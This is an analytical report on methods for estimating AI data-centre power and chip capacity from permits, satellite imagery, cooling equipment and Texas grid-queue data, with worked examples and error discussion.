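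Emission limits are an even weaker guide to size. OPB's *How we reported the story about emissions from data center generators* (2026) examined 14 large Amazon data centres in Oregon, whose permits set limits for regular maintenance, which requires running the generators for only about 12 hours a year. Two sites with identical generators could therefore have different limits because one expected to test them for longer.

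Gas turbine permits are also difficult to interpret, because the turbines may be the main power supply or a reserve. Abilene's permits cover 10 turbines and 62 diesel generators. The turbines may run continuously, but Crusoe said they would serve only as backup, according to Floodlight's *This permit, common for dry cleaners, is now being used*. Their 360 megawatts would cover the first two buildings, which need about 294 megawatts at full load. The complete campus has eight buildings and needs nearly 1,200 megawatts, so an estimate based on the turbine permit alone would have understated its power needs by more than two-thirds.

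Turbine capacity is a better guide to power use when a site has no grid connection. Cleanview found from permit documents that Crusoe applied in January 2026 to build a 933-megawatt gas plant at Goodnight for two buildings that would not use the grid. Those buildings could draw at most 933 megawatts, and would probably draw less because an isolated site needs spare turbines for breakdowns and maintenance.

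A permit application doesn't guarantee that a project will go ahead as planned. The Texas Tribune reports that Abilene's developers want to add 41 turbines and 18 generators, but Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* notes that OpenAI has pulled out of the planned expansion there. The equipment might still serve another customer, but including it in a forecast of OpenAI's capacity would be a mistake.

Some operators have also installed more than their permits allowed. *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*, a report by the Federation of American Scientists, cites aerial photographs from spring 2025 that showed 35 gas turbines at Colossus, xAI's data centre in Memphis, when the company had permission for 15. A satellite image showed 12 by October. In *One of East Coast's largest data centers accused of 'violating federal law'*, Floodlight used a thermal camera on a drone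 to show a partly built AI data centre in New Jersey running on more than 60 gas generators without permits. Comparing permits with images can reveal undeclared equipment like this, as well as permitted equipment that a developer never built.

### What satellite images add

Free images from Europe's Sentinel-2 satellites are good enough to follow construction. The satellites photograph most land every few days, but each pixel covers an area ten metres across, so only large changes such as cleared land or a new roof are visible. Counting the fans on a cooling unit requires a resolution of about 30 centimetres. Commercial images cost from about $15 to several hundred dollars per square kilometre, so analysts usually buy only a few for each site.

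From above, a data centre looks much like a warehouse, so Epoch AI looks for cooling units around the building or on its roof, rows of backup generators along the sides, and an electrical substation nearby. A large building with only lorries and loading bays around it is probably a warehouse. The Federation of American Scientists considers satellite images poorly suited to finding data centres from scratch, and Epoch AI usually starts from a news report or company statement. Once Epoch AI knows the rough location, it can sometimes identify a data centre by its familiar design. After reading that Amazon had data centres in Madison County, Mississippi, it found them by looking for buildings like Amazon's data centres in Indiana.

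Satellite images are particularly useful for checking companies' claims about their progress. On 21 April 2025 the developer Khazna announced that the steel structures of its data centre in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates, were complete. An image taken 18 days earlier shows unfinished foundations. Khazna may have meant something narrower by "steel structures", but its original schedule was also unrealistic. In October 2024 it expected the site to be operational by the third quarter of 2025, yet the roof was still unfinished in November 2025. Its earlier claim to have broken ground was accurate, so a company's statements about work already under way may deserve more trust than its predicted opening dates.

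Land clearing gives the longest warning, though the lead time varies widely. The dates below are from Epoch AI's entries for the sites, including *Google Omaha* (2026), *Microsoft Fairwater Wisconsin* (2026) and *Huawei Horinger* (2026).

| Site | Land clearing began | First building operational | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stargate Abilene, Texas | May 2024 | September 2025 | 16 months |
| Huawei Horinger, China | October 2023 | June 2025 | 20 months |
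| Google Omaha, Nebraska | November 2021 | April 2024 | 28 months |
| Microsoft Fairwater, Wisconsin | July 2023 | April 2026 | 33 months |
| Google Lincoln, Nebraska | June 2023 | May 2026 | 35 months |

Assuming two years from bare earth to operation would have been wrong by four to eleven months at these five sites. Estimates made from later construction stages have a narrower range. Epoch AI estimates that the first two Omaha buildings began operating six and eight months after their roofs were complete. At Fairwater, the cooling units and generators looked complete in September 2025, almost seven months before Microsoft announced that the first building was operational.

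Satellite images can also reveal a change of plan. Microsoft received approval for 15 more buildings at Fairwater in January 2026, according to the data-centre directory Baxtel. By May the company had regraded the land northwest of the first two buildings for a new design with nine buildings. A forecast that counted all 15 as under construction would have greatly overstated the work under way.

It is harder to tell when the computers inside a finished building start running. Construction vehicles leave and rows of parked cars appear, but the cars only show that people are there. Water vapour above a cooling tower is better evidence, because it means the tower is removing heat. In January 2026, five of the seven towers at each of two Council Bluffs buildings were giving off vapour, which Epoch AI took as a sign that the buildings were close to full capacity. Vapour is easier to see in cold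 weather, so a tower with no visible vapour in summer may still be running.

Thermal cameras could improve estimates of a data centre's power use, since almost all the electricity a computer uses becomes heat. HotSat-2, a commercial satellite launched in March 2026, can take thermal images at a resolution of 3.5 metres. The Federation of American Scientists suggests using such images to study heat from roofs, cooling units and substations. The images could show whether a data hall is running, but no one has yet published a reliable way to calculate its power use from the temperature of its roof.

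### From cooling units to chips

Epoch AI's method works because a data centre must remove heat as fast as its computers produce it. Its researchers first identify the type of cooling unit. An air-cooled chiller looks like a long box with many small fans, while a cooling tower, which works by evaporation, has a few large ones. They then count the units and estimate the capacity of each from the number of fans, their diameter or the area the unit covers. They derived the relationship between these measurements and capacity from the specifications of hundreds of cooling products.

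The next step converts cooling into IT power:

IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

The cooling overhead allows for heat from power supplies, lighting and other equipment that isn't part of the computers. Total power follows from the PUE at full load:

total power = IT power × peak PUE

Epoch AI normally assumes a peak PUE of 1.2 for hyperscalers and 1.4 for other companies.

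Google's Omaha site shows how a permit can test the first step. Epoch AI's account of its method pictures a building with seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across, and gives a modelled cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts. The permit gives the flow of water through the towers as 144,480 gallons per minute. By a standard conversion, every three gallons per minute remove 4.396 kilowatts of heat:

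144,480 ÷ 3 × 4.396 kW = 211.7 MW

The two figures differ by less than 1%. However, the permit's flow covers 14 towers in two buildings, not seven in one, so each building has about 106 megawatts of cooling. The figures match only if the model's 210.5 megawatts also covers both buildings. Epoch AI's current entry for the site supports the lower capacity, with 79 megawatts of IT power per building. Cleanview lists 87 megawatts for the third building, without specifying whether that includes cooling. Assigning the whole flow to one building would double its estimated capacity, a larger error than most in the cooling model.

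The last step is from IT power to chips:

number of chips = IT power ÷ (power per chip × server overhead × IT overhead)

Server overhead covers the ordinary processors, memory and networking inside an AI server. IT overhead covers computing equipment outside those servers. For Nvidia's GB200 rack the two are about 1.53 and 1.14, which multiply to 1.74. A site with 100 megawatts of IT power and chips that use 1.2 kilowatts each could therefore hold:

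100,000 kW ÷ (1.2 kW × 1.74) ≈ 48,000 chips

Without the overheads, the estimate would be 83,000 chips. The same calculation for one Abilene building, with 103 megawatts of IT power, gives about 49,000 chips, close to the 50,000 that Epoch AI assumes for the first building.

Images can't show which chips are inside a data centre. Where no company has disclosed them, Epoch AI infers the model from what the owner was buying about one quarter before the building opened. Any error in its estimates of chip sales and ownership therefore carries over to the results. Some of its ownership estimates, such as xAI's, come from its work on data centres. To avoid circular reasoning, it uses only the ownership estimates that don't depend on that work.

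### How accurate are the estimates?

In two cases Epoch AI obtained a site's true cooling capacity, and it describes its estimates there as near-perfect. Compared with other reference values, such as IT power calculated from a known number of chips, the model's results were between 77% and 118% of the reference. Those comparisons overstate its accuracy, because Epoch AI adjusted the model after seeing some of the same data. A further analysis found that an estimate of IT power is within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80% of the time. For an estimate of 100 megawatts, that range is 71 to 140 megawatts, or roughly 34,000 to 67,000 chips in the earlier example.

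Manufacturers' specifications allow for larger errors, because a cooling unit's real capacity could be half or twice what the model predicts, depending on how the operator runs it. Adding up many sites reduces errors that vary randomly between sites, but not errors they share, such as an assumed overhead that is wrong for a whole generation of servers.

Abilene shows the value of several independent sources. Epoch AI had six estimates of total power per building, based on company reports, cooling equipment or chip counts. They ranged from 139 to 190 megawatts, and Epoch chose 147. In September 2026 Oracle said that the customer had received six of the eight buildings, with 618 megawatts. That is 103 megawatts of IT power per building, or about 147 megawatts of total power at a PUE slightly above 1.4. But Crusoe had already reported the same IT power per building, so Oracle's figure is better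 evidence of how many buildings were ready than of the accuracy of Epoch's model.

The worst error that Epoch AI describes was at Fairwater, where it mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling towers and its model gave 1.5 gigawatts for a single building. A cooling tower removes much more heat than dry equipment with fans of the same size, because most of its cooling comes from evaporation, so the mistake greatly inflated the estimate. Epoch AI now puts the building at 369 megawatts of IT power. The researchers caught the mistake because 1.5 gigawatts was implausible for a building of that size. A similar mistake at a smaller site might have gone unnoticed, which is a good reason to check a permit for the type of cooling before counting fans.

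Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz argued in late 2024 that satellite images were of limited use for tracking computing power, because they reveal little about the number and type of chips or how much electricity a site uses. The Federation of American Scientists agrees that images can't show what is inside, but thinks they are good enough for broad estimates of capacity and for checking construction. Later results support both views, since power estimates have generally been good, but a site's estimated computing capacity can still change greatly depending on which chips it is thought to contain. In November 2026, Epoch AI's *AI data centers updates* (2026) recorded a cut in the estimated capacity of Huawei's site in Wuhu, China, from 97,000 to 53,000 H100e, because Epoch AI had changed its view of which chips were there. The site's estimated power barely changed, from 199 to 197 megawatts.

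### Horinger, a site with few permits

The method is harder to apply in China, where many of the permits that analysts use in the United States are unavailable. *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026) reports that estimates of the country's total data-centre capacity differ by a factor of 15. Its own count, made for SemiAnalysis, covers more than 1,000 facilities of all kinds and totals over 24 gigawatts.

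In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) studied in detail Huawei's campus in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, one of China's largest AI sites. The campus has three zones with nearly identical three-storey buildings, but in the north zone one building had only three cooling towers and a few small chillers, and its neighbour had no visible cooling. Cottier and Bye concluded that these two buildings were unlikely to house powerful AI chips. An estimate based on the number of buildings or their floor area would have included them and overstated the site's capacity.

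That left four apparently complete buildings with dense cooling equipment, for which the model gave 286 megawatts of IT power. Epoch AI lowers this to about 216 megawatts in its entry for the site, because about 76% of racks in the surrounding development zone are reportedly in use. The adjustment is sensible, but the zone's average may not hold for Huawei's buildings. If all their racks were in use, the site's capacity would be almost a third higher than Epoch AI's estimate.

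The images showed signs that three of the buildings were operating. Vapour was rising from some towers on one building, and the fans on all three had coloured "ghosts". These appear because a satellite records different colours a fraction of a second apart, so a moving blade is in a different place in each. The fourth building showed no such signs. A local government notice from September 2026 announced that this building had passed a "completion acceptance" step before entering operation, and Epoch AI allowed another three months for installing servers. Such notices can partly replace a building permit, though this one came at the end of construction rather than the beginning.

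The three working buildings have an estimated 170 megawatts of power. To estimate which chips they contain, Cottier and Bye used Huawei's estimated sales and assumed that chips begin operating four months after they are sold. They arrived at about 105,000 Ascend 910C and 8,000 Ascend 910B chips, or 81,000 H100e. As a check, they calculated that the site would have used about 11% of all the 910C chips sold by March 2026, a plausible share for one of Huawei's largest sites.

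The 90% interval is 36,000 to 141,000 H100e, so the true figure could be less than half the central estimate. The comparison with American sites is more reliable because the gap is so large. Even at the top of its interval, Horinger would have about a seventh of Abilene's computing capacity. Horinger has about 480 H100e per megawatt of IT power, compared with about 1,240 at Abilene, because Nvidia's chips do much more computation with the same electricity.

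### What the database misses

Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) described a database of 13 American AI data centres with about 15% of the world's AI computing capacity. By December 2026 the database covered 99 sites with 15.7 gigawatts of IT power and an estimated 46% of deployed AI computing capacity, with a 90% interval of 30% to 79%. Estimating the world total from the database therefore means multiplying by between 1.3 and 3.3. A rise in the database's total may reflect the discovery of older sites rather than new construction, and Epoch AI's change log lists the two separately.

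Small sites account for some of the missing capacity. Many AI data centres below 100 megawatts attract little press coverage, and some occupy existing buildings in cities, with nothing distinctive visible from above. Together they could hold a lot of chips. Epoch AI's coverage is also deliberately uneven. It accepts smaller sites abroad than in the United States and mostly leaves out those that opened before 2024.

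Amazon's standard data centres can hold tens of thousands of its Trainium chips but have no obvious fans outside, so the cooling model doesn't work on them. Epoch AI expects this design to become less practical as servers use more power in less space. For now, an estimate of Amazon's capacity from images alone would probably be too low. Generator permits or the company's own statements are more useful.

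Data centres are hardest to forecast in places that don't put permits online. Satellites can follow construction once it begins, but before then an announcement may be the only evidence. For this reason, the database includes planned sites only when work has started and completion looks likely, so it reaches only two or three years ahead.

Rental deals between AI developers and cloud companies are often secret, so Epoch AI marks many owners and users as "speculative". A wrong guess can also distort estimates of a site's chips and computing capacity. In October 2026, Epoch AI provisionally identified Meta as the owner of the chips at a site in Cedar Rapids, Iowa. The same revision changed the expected mix of chips and cut the site's projected computing capacity by 39%.

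## Grid connection requests, power contracts and utility filings

Developers often request electricity before they clear any land, so requests for grid connections can give years of warning about new data centres. But a request costs very little compared with a building. By April 2026, developers had requested more than five times as much power as the Texas grid had ever delivered at once. Much of what they proposed will probably never be built, so an analyst has to work out which requests are likely to become working sites.

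### From a request to a live connection

The details vary by state, but a large American site usually goes through these steps:

| Step | What happens | Public record |
|---|---|---|
| Request | The developer asks the local utility for a certain amount of power by a certain date | Totals in the grid operator's queue |
| Study | Engineers test whether the grid can carry the load | Queue totals by stage |
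| Contract | The developer provides financial security and pays towards new equipment | Utilities' reports to investors |
| Construction | The utility and the developer build lines and substations | Utility commission cases, building permits |
| Final checks | The grid operator tests stability and approves the connection | Operator's lists of sites close to approval |
| Use | The site starts drawing power | Operator's figures for peak consumption |

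A state utility commission regulates what utilities charge and, in many states, which power lines they build. Its case files can contain more detail than a grid connection queue because a utility has to justify a new line by the demand it will serve. However, the files often omit the customer's name.

US-listed companies that use the power must normally report a major contract within four business days, and their accounts describe large leases that have not yet started. A rise in those leases suggests that more data centres are coming, but companies report them in dollars and seldom name the site.

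Contracts to buy electricity are harder to link to a particular building. In September 2024 Microsoft agreed to buy 20 years of output from a reactor of about 835 megawatts at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. The purchase offsets power that its data centres use across the regional grid, so it doesn't show that Microsoft is building an 835-megawatt data centre. The capacity in a solar contract can be even more misleading, because a 400-megawatt solar farm that runs at an average of 25% of capacity supplies only as much energy as a constant 100 megawatts.

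### The Texas queue

The Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT), which runs the grid for most of the state, publishes unusually detailed figures on large loads, meaning sites that ask for 75 megawatts or more. In its April 2026 report, ERCOT (2026) divided 445.8 gigawatts of requests into five groups:

| Status | Gigawatts | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| No studies submitted | 321 | 72.0% |
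| Under ERCOT review | 93.7 | 21.0% |
| Study requirements met | 22 | 4.9% |
| Approved to energise but not operating | 3.2 | 0.7% |
| Observed energised | 5.9 | 1.3% |

ERCOT's "no studies submitted" category includes more than new projects, because when ERCOT reviews a study and approves only part of the requested power, it moves the rest back to that category.

ERCOT counts load as "observed energised" only when it has seen the site draw power. The 5.9 gigawatts is the sum of each site's highest recorded consumption, even if the peaks occurred years apart. The sites' peaks in April added up to 4.0 gigawatts, or 44% of the 9.0 gigawatts approved, according to the monthly overview from ERCOT (2026). The all-time figure is the better guide to installed equipment because some large loads are cryptocurrency mines, which can switch equipment off when electricity is expensive.

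The total for large-load requests to ERCOT has grown very quickly. Latitude Media's *ERCOT’s large load queue has nearly quadrupled in a single year* gives the figures for 2024 and 2025. ERCOT (2026) gives the figure for February, Billo's *Interconnection and Grid Analysis Update* (2026) gives the one for March, and New Project Media's *ERCOT large-load requests climb to 438 GW* gives the one for May. In July, ERCOT's chief executive, Vegas, told a Texas Senate committee that the total had reached 474 gigawatts, about 90% of it for data centres (*ERCOT Update*, 2026).

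| Date | Requests (gigawatts) |
|---|---|
| End of 2024 | 63 |
| November 2025 | 226 |
| February 2026 | 232 |
| 26 March 2026 | 410 |
| April 2026 | 446 |
| Late May 2026 | 438 |
| June 2026 | 474 |

Approved load rose 1.5%, from 8,876 megawatts in the February edition of ERCOT's *Large Load Interconnection Status Update* (2026) to 9,012 megawatts in April, while requests nearly doubled.

### Measuring how many requests succeed

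The 5.9 gigawatts energised are 1.3% of the 445.8 gigawatts requested. *ERCOT · Large-load interconnection · the public record*, on the website lli-radar, makes a similar comparison using a single month's consumption and gives a figure of 0.9%.

Neither percentage is a completion rate, because most of the requests were not yet due. At least 86% of the power in the April queue had entered it since the end of 2024. When the queue had just passed 200 gigawatts, in late 2025, most projects aimed to start by the second quarter of 2028, and some as late as 2031 (Henry, *Large Load Update*). Even if every developer had finished on time, only a small share of the requested power could have been in use by April 2026.

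The percentage also falls whenever new requests arrive. With 5.9 gigawatts running, it would have fallen from 2.5% in February to 1.3% in April even if no project had failed.

A proper completion rate follows the requests that were due by a given date:

completion rate = power in service by the date ÷ all power requested for service by that date

A completion rate must compare requested capacity with running capacity for the same projects. Suppose developers requested 10 gigawatts for service by the end of 2025. By that date, 4 gigawatts were running, developers had cancelled 2 and the other 4 were late, so the completion rate was 40%. If 3 of the late gigawatts opened during 2026, the rate would rise to 70% by the end of that year.

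The calculation has to include the cancelled projects. Without them, the rate at the end of 2025 would be 4 ÷ 8, or 50%. Anyone working from the latest queue could easily leave them out, because cancelled projects are removed from its total. The March edition of ERCOT's *Large Load Interconnection Status Update* (2026) reports such removals in early 2026. ERCOT's public reports mostly give totals rather than a list of projects, so outsiders cannot follow each request.

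ERCOT can, and ERCOT's *Long Term Load Forecast Update 2025 2031 and Methodology Changes* (2025) gives three results:

- Large loads due in 2022–2024 entered service about 220 days late on average.
- Data centres due in those years used 49.8% of the power they had requested.
- Of the load due in 2024 that was backed by an "officer letter", 55.4% was in service by February 2025.

An officer letter is a utility executive's written statement about a project that has no signed contract. S&P Global reports that a 2023 state law requires ERCOT to include load from these projects in its forecasts.

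The average delay is probably an underestimate, because it can't include the full delay of projects that have not yet opened. The 55.4% may also understate the final completion rate, because some late projects may have opened after ERCOT took its count. For example, a site due in December 2024 that ran 220 days late would have opened in July 2025, five months after the count.

For a data centre backed only by an officer letter, ERCOT multiplied the two percentages, as ERCOT's *2025 RTP Load Update* (2025) explains. A request for 100 megawatts would therefore count as:

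100 × 0.554 × 0.498 = 27.6 megawatts

The calculation is reasonable if data centres accounting for 55.4% of the load open and use 49.8% of the power they requested. If the 49.8% already includes data centres that had not opened, the calculation counts some of the shortfall twice.

ERCOT counted contracted load at 100% in the same planning exercise, although the 49.8% figure suggests that even completed data centres use much less power than they request. Planning for the full contracted amount makes sense for a grid operator, but not for someone forecasting chip deployment. At 2,000 watts of site power per accelerator, the difference between 100 megawatts and 49.8 megawatts is about 25,000 chips.

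### Why ERCOT set the historical rate aside

In April 2026, ERCOT preliminarily forecast peak demand of 368 gigawatts in 2032, compared with a record of 85.5. The forecast drew on utilities' submissions, and ERCOT expected actual growth to be lower. In a May notice, ERCOT (2026) proposed two ways to correct the forecast: applying the rate at which earlier computing loads had actually connected, or counting only the most advanced projects in Batch Zero, its new process for studying large requests together.

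ERCOT recommended the second, and the Public Utility Commission of Texas agreed in June. According to ERCOT (2026), the commissioners said it would base planning on "actual numbers" and that the batch process had already been through extensive public comment.

There is also a good statistical argument for their choice. The historical percentages come from projects due in 2022–2024, when the queue was much smaller, and the requests of 2026 are probably more speculative on average. Applying the old rate to all of them could make the forecast far too high. But a list of advanced projects can't be read as a forecast either, because some will be late and many will use less power than they requested. It would be better to estimate a separate completion rate for the advanced projects, but few of them have come due yet.

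### Duplicate requests and the price of a place in the queue

A developer that wants one 500-megawatt data centre may request power at three sites and build at whichever gets a connection first. The queue then contains 1,500 megawatts of requests for 500 megawatts of real demand. Other requests are speculative, such as those from landowners who hope to sell their sites to a technology company.

Texas has tried to discourage speculative and duplicate requests with Senate Bill 6, a 2025 law on large loads. Developers must now show that they control the site and have funding for the project, and they must disclose similar requests elsewhere. Disclosure makes duplicates easier to find but does not by itself remove them from the total.

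Under Batch Zero, ERCOT also requires financial security of $50,000 per megawatt, or $25 million for a 500-megawatt site. That is enough to deter a speculator with little money. But the site would cost around $15 billion once full of servers, based on Epoch AI's estimate of $38 billion per gigawatt of IT power. The security is less than 0.2% of that cost, so a large technology company could easily afford to keep three requests open.

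Evidence of construction is therefore more convincing than the deposit. Depending on how a project qualifies for Batch Zero, its developer may have to confirm that it has ordered equipment with long delivery times, hired a building contractor and found a customer for the computing capacity. ERCOT (2026) can then ask for purchase orders and contracts, and it planned to inspect some sites due to connect soon.

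ERCOT sorts the requests into three classes. "Base load" covers the most mature projects, which keep their full requested power without another study. "Studied load" goes into a joint study that decides how much power each project can have in each year from 2028 to 2032. ERCOT leaves the rest for a later batch. Its preliminary figures for 28 July 2026 were:

| Preliminary status | Projects | Gigawatts |
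|---|---|---|
| Base load | 150 | 65 |
| Base or studied, still undecided | 49 | 25 |
| Studied load | 127 | 114 |
| Excluded, no technical model | 47 | 20 |
| Excluded, no qualifying study | 315 | 274 |

These add up to 498 gigawatts, more than the June total of 474, possibly because of later requests. About 205 gigawatts appeared eligible, while ERCOT had expected 100 gigawatts or more about a month earlier. This difference is a reason to doubt that the new rules had removed most of the speculative projects.

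The base load is the most useful part for a forecast, although it includes some sites that are already running. If its projects used 49.8% of the power they requested, as earlier data centres did, they would draw about 32 of the 65 gigawatts. The share could be higher because these projects have passed stricter tests than most earlier ones.

On 3 August Governor Greg Abbott ordered an audit of data centres waiting to connect, and ERCOT stopped approving new large ones. ERCOT issued provisional classifications on 3 September, according to its *Batch Zero Conditional Classification issued to Transmission and/or Distribution Service Providers* (2026). It is due to report on the audit on 10 December.

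Estimates of how much load the audit will delay differ widely because they cover different periods. ERCOT counted 17 data centres and cryptocurrency mines that needed only its final approval and could have connected by the end of 2026. Their combined peak demand will reach 6.6 gigawatts only after five years of growth. Patel (2026), in *Texas Audit Could Delay 49.8 GW of Data Center Load*, reports that the research firm BNEF put the load at risk of delay at 49.8 gigawatts. ERCOT's figure is the better guide to how many chips were waiting for power in late 2026.

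ERCOT's stability studies provide the best short-term forecast. A large site must be in one of these quarterly studies before it can connect. In August 2026 ERCOT expected the study for first-quarter 2027 connections to include six loads totalling 1,959 megawatts. Another 17 loads, totalling 6,874 megawatts, could qualify for the study covering the second quarter.

ERCOT published these figures on 20 August, 134 to 223 days before the planned first-quarter connections. At 2,000 watts per accelerator, the six loads could power at most 980,000 chips. The actual number in early 2027 will be much lower if some of the loads are not AI data centres, or if they take several years to reach full power. The figures would give a longer net lead on chips installed after a site's connection date than on the connection itself.

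### How new rules distort the figures

The jump in March 2026 shows how a rule change can affect the queue. ERCOT received 198 new requests in the first quarter, as it prepared to move to batch studies, and the total rose by 178 gigawatts, or 77%. If the new requests accounted for the whole increase, they averaged about 900 megawatts each. Many came from a single utility, Oncor, according to RTO Insider's *ERCOT Large Load Interconnection Queue Hits 410 GW* (2026). Demand for AI computing almost certainly did not grow that much in three months. More likely, developers wanted a place before the rules changed, and Oncor submitted a large backlog at once.

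A later fall in the queue could be just as misleading. The 274 gigawatts of requests without a qualifying study missed the first batch. If developers withdrew half of that capacity and applied again later, the queue would temporarily shrink by 137 gigawatts without any change in the number of data centres under construction.

The simplest remedy is to split the series at each change and calculate growth only within each period. According to ERCOT's *Large Load Interconnection Process Q&A* (2025), Texas had an interim process for large loads until regulators approved permanent rules in May 2025. Batch Zero replaced those rules in July 2026, and the next batch is expected to open around June 2027, according to Data Center Frontier's *ERCOT Puts Texas AI Megawatts to the Test*. Approved and energised load should be less sensitive to these changes than the total, though the audit has interrupted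 approvals too.

New rules could also change the delay between request and use. Rhodes and Weber (2026), in *The Texas Flex*, argue for "connect and manage", which lets a site connect before the grid has all the lines it needs, provided the site cuts demand when the existing lines are full. If Texas adopted this for data centres, the 220-day average would probably overstate the delay, and a connection would no longer guarantee full power at every hour.

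### What 41 gigawatts of contracts mean

Utilities' contracts are stronger evidence than the queue because the customer has committed money. American Electric Power reported in its first-quarter 2026 results that its subsidiary AEP Texas had 41 gigawatts of contracted new load through 2030. Data centres, including cryptocurrency mines, made up 88% of it, or about 36 gigawatts. AEP Texas requires control of the site, proof of financial capability and money up front for construction.

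Even so, the contracts covered far more load than had met the grid study requirements. In April, all of Texas had only about 25 gigawatts of large load that had met ERCOT's study requirements but was not yet operating. At least 16 of AEP's 41 gigawatts must have been at an earlier stage, unless the company included many smaller sites or counted its contracts differently.

AEP also warns that the timing depends on available resources. If its data centres eventually used 49.8% of their contracted power, they would need 18 gigawatts, about three times the most ERCOT had ever observed from all large loads. Eighteen gigawatts might be a sensible central estimate of the eventual load, but not of the load by 2030. Utilities also have a reason to emphasise large totals, because regulators let them earn a return on the lines they build and investors value that growth.

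Figures from different utilities may not be comparable. CenterPoint, which serves Houston, had 14 gigawatts of large loads that would probably qualify for Batch Zero, according to *CenterPoint says 14 GW likely eligible for Texas’ ‘Batch Zero’ large-load interconnection* (Walton, 2026). Eligibility is a weaker test than a contract, so adding this figure to AEP's 41 gigawatts would give a total with no clear meaning.

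### Virginia and Ireland

Virginia has more data centres than any other state, and its largest utility, Dominion Energy, divides its data-centre contracts into three stages. The customer first authorises engineering work on a substation, then its construction, and finally signs an agreement to take electricity. Dominion's total was about 40 gigawatts at the end of 2024, almost the same as AEP Texas's in 2026, but Dominion's included projects that had paid only for engineering work. The breakdown is more useful than a single total because an analyst can track how much capacity moves from one stage to the next.

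Virginia's figures may soon have a break too. Interconnection.fyi's *Queue Update* reports that in July 2026 the state's chief energy officer intervened in a Dominion rate case and asked for large loads to be studied in groups. If Virginia adopts this, developers may rush to apply before a deadline, as they seem to have done in Texas.

Ireland's Central Statistics Office publishes data centres' electricity consumption based on meter readings, which avoids the problem of speculative requests. Data centres' share of the country's metered electricity rose from 5% in 2015 to 21% in 2023. However, the 2023 figure appeared in July 2024, so it gave no advance notice. It also covers all data centres, not only those used for AI.

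Irish connection requests would be a poor measure of developers' interest in building data centres. The national grid company, EirGrid, largely stopped offering new connections to data centres around Dublin for several years because the local grid was short of capacity. A low number of requests during that time reflected the restriction more than a lack of interest.

### Power that the queue misses

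A data centre with an on-site gas plant may request less grid power than its total demand, or more than it will normally draw from the grid. Suppose a site needs 400 megawatts and has a 300-megawatt gas plant. If it requests only the remaining 100 megawatts, the queue understates its size by three-quarters. If it requests all 400 as a precaution, the request matches its total demand, but the site may draw only 100 from the grid and appear mostly idle. Sites with no grid connection, such as the two Goodnight buildings with their own gas plant, make no request.

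The queue for new power stations can fill part of this gap. Billo reports that new generation sharing a site with large loads has risen markedly since late 2025. Proposed gas plants in ERCOT's generator queue grew from 64.7 gigawatts at the end of April 2026 to 77.6 at the end of June, while solar and batteries barely changed. In the two weeks to 10 July, developers added another 14 gigawatts, almost all of it gas, according to Interconnection.fyi's *Colocation in ERCOT Evolves, Virginia Fast Track, and More* (2026). Some of these plants will sell to the grid instead of supplying data centres, so air permits are still the better way to match a turbine to a data centre.

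A data centre can also use an existing industrial connection. If a steelworks has a 200-megawatt connection and uses 130, it could supply the other 70 megawatts to a data centre next door without requesting a larger connection. The utility would sell more electricity, but an observer could not tell from its total sales whether furnaces or servers had used it. Cryptocurrency mines present a similar problem because their owners can replace mining machines with accelerators behind the same connection.

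Texas regulators have considered a separate customer class, "large computational load", for sites where computing equipment uses at least half of the power. This would distinguish data centres from steelworks, though probably not AI sites from cryptocurrency mines.

The 75-megawatt threshold also leaves out many smaller sites. In April 2026 ERCOT knew of 157 data centres and cryptocurrency mines that had asked for between 25 and 75 megawatts each, or 8.8 gigawatts in total. They do not go through Batch Zero, and the August pause did not apply to them. A developer that asks for 74 megawatts can therefore avoid the new process and still have enough power for about 37,000 accelerators.

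## Why delivered chips are not yet working chips

An accelerator can reach its owner months before the site that will house it has electricity. Sales and customs records don't show what happens after delivery, so deployment estimates based on them have to allow for this delay. Epoch AI notes that detailed evidence on the delay is lacking. Even a small error in estimating it matters, because about two-thirds of all the AI computing capacity sold by the end of 2025 was sold that year.

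### What a rack still needs

A rack of Nvidia GB200s holds 72 accelerators and draws about 130 kilowatts. It cannot run until the hall has that much spare power and pipes to carry coolant to the chips. Technicians then network it with other racks and test it for leaks, overheating and faulty parts.

Published timings are available for some of these needs. The construction time below is from Axios' *Global AI data center boom hits delays* (2026), the wait for power is from Fortune (2025), and the wait for transformers is from Slashdot. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) gives the installation time at CoreWeave, which rents out Nvidia chips.

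| What the rack needs | Reported time |
|---|---|
| A building | Typically 12–18 months |
| A grid connection | About three years in most of the United States, up to seven in northern Virginia |
| High-power transformers | 24–30 months before 2020, longer now |
| Installation | About three months at CoreWeave in May 2025, "within weeks" by late 2025 |

CoreWeave's figure covers the time from delivery until the hardware earns money, but does not show how much of that time went to cooling, networking or tests. New designs can take longer. In early 2025, overheating reportedly delayed the deployment of many GB200 racks for months after cloud companies had received them.

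Much of this work can go on at the same time, so the slowest part sets the date:

start of work = latest of (hall ready, power ready, rack delivered) + installation time

Suppose a hall is ready on 1 February, the rack arrives on 1 March and power arrives on 1 July. If installation takes a month once all three are in place, the rack starts running on 1 August, five months after delivery. Four of those months are spent waiting for power.

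A finished data centre can also stand empty. Tom's Hardware describes two in Santa Clara, California, that may go unused for years because the local utility, whose grid upgrades are due by 2028, is short of capacity. Earlier in 2026, the newsletter Where's Your Ed At reported that a third building at Stargate Abilene was complete but had barely any equipment inside. Someone looking at satellite images might have thought it was working.

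### One quarter, or two?

Epoch AI usually assumes that a chip is deployed one quarter after it is sold. When estimating AI developers' computing capacity, it allows for a lag of half a quarter to two quarters. These figures are based mainly on CoreWeave's three-month lag between delivery and deployment. That lag excludes server assembly, which can also happen after the sale but comes before delivery to the cloud company.

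With steady growth, the share of chips already running is:

share running = 1 ÷ (yearly growth factor)^(delay in years)

Emberson estimates in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* that total AI computing capacity grows about 3.3-fold a year. At that rate, a one-quarter delay before chips start running would leave 26% of all computing capacity ever sold not yet running, and a two-quarter delay would leave 45%. Epoch AI's estimates for the end of 2025 imply slightly smaller shares, 20% and 40%. Of the 20 million H100e sold by then, 16 million would have been running with a one-quarter delay and 12 million with a two-quarter delay.

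The same assumption is why Epoch AI estimates that Google owned about 5 million H100e at that time but was running only 3.4 million. Nobody has observed the other 1.6 million in storage.

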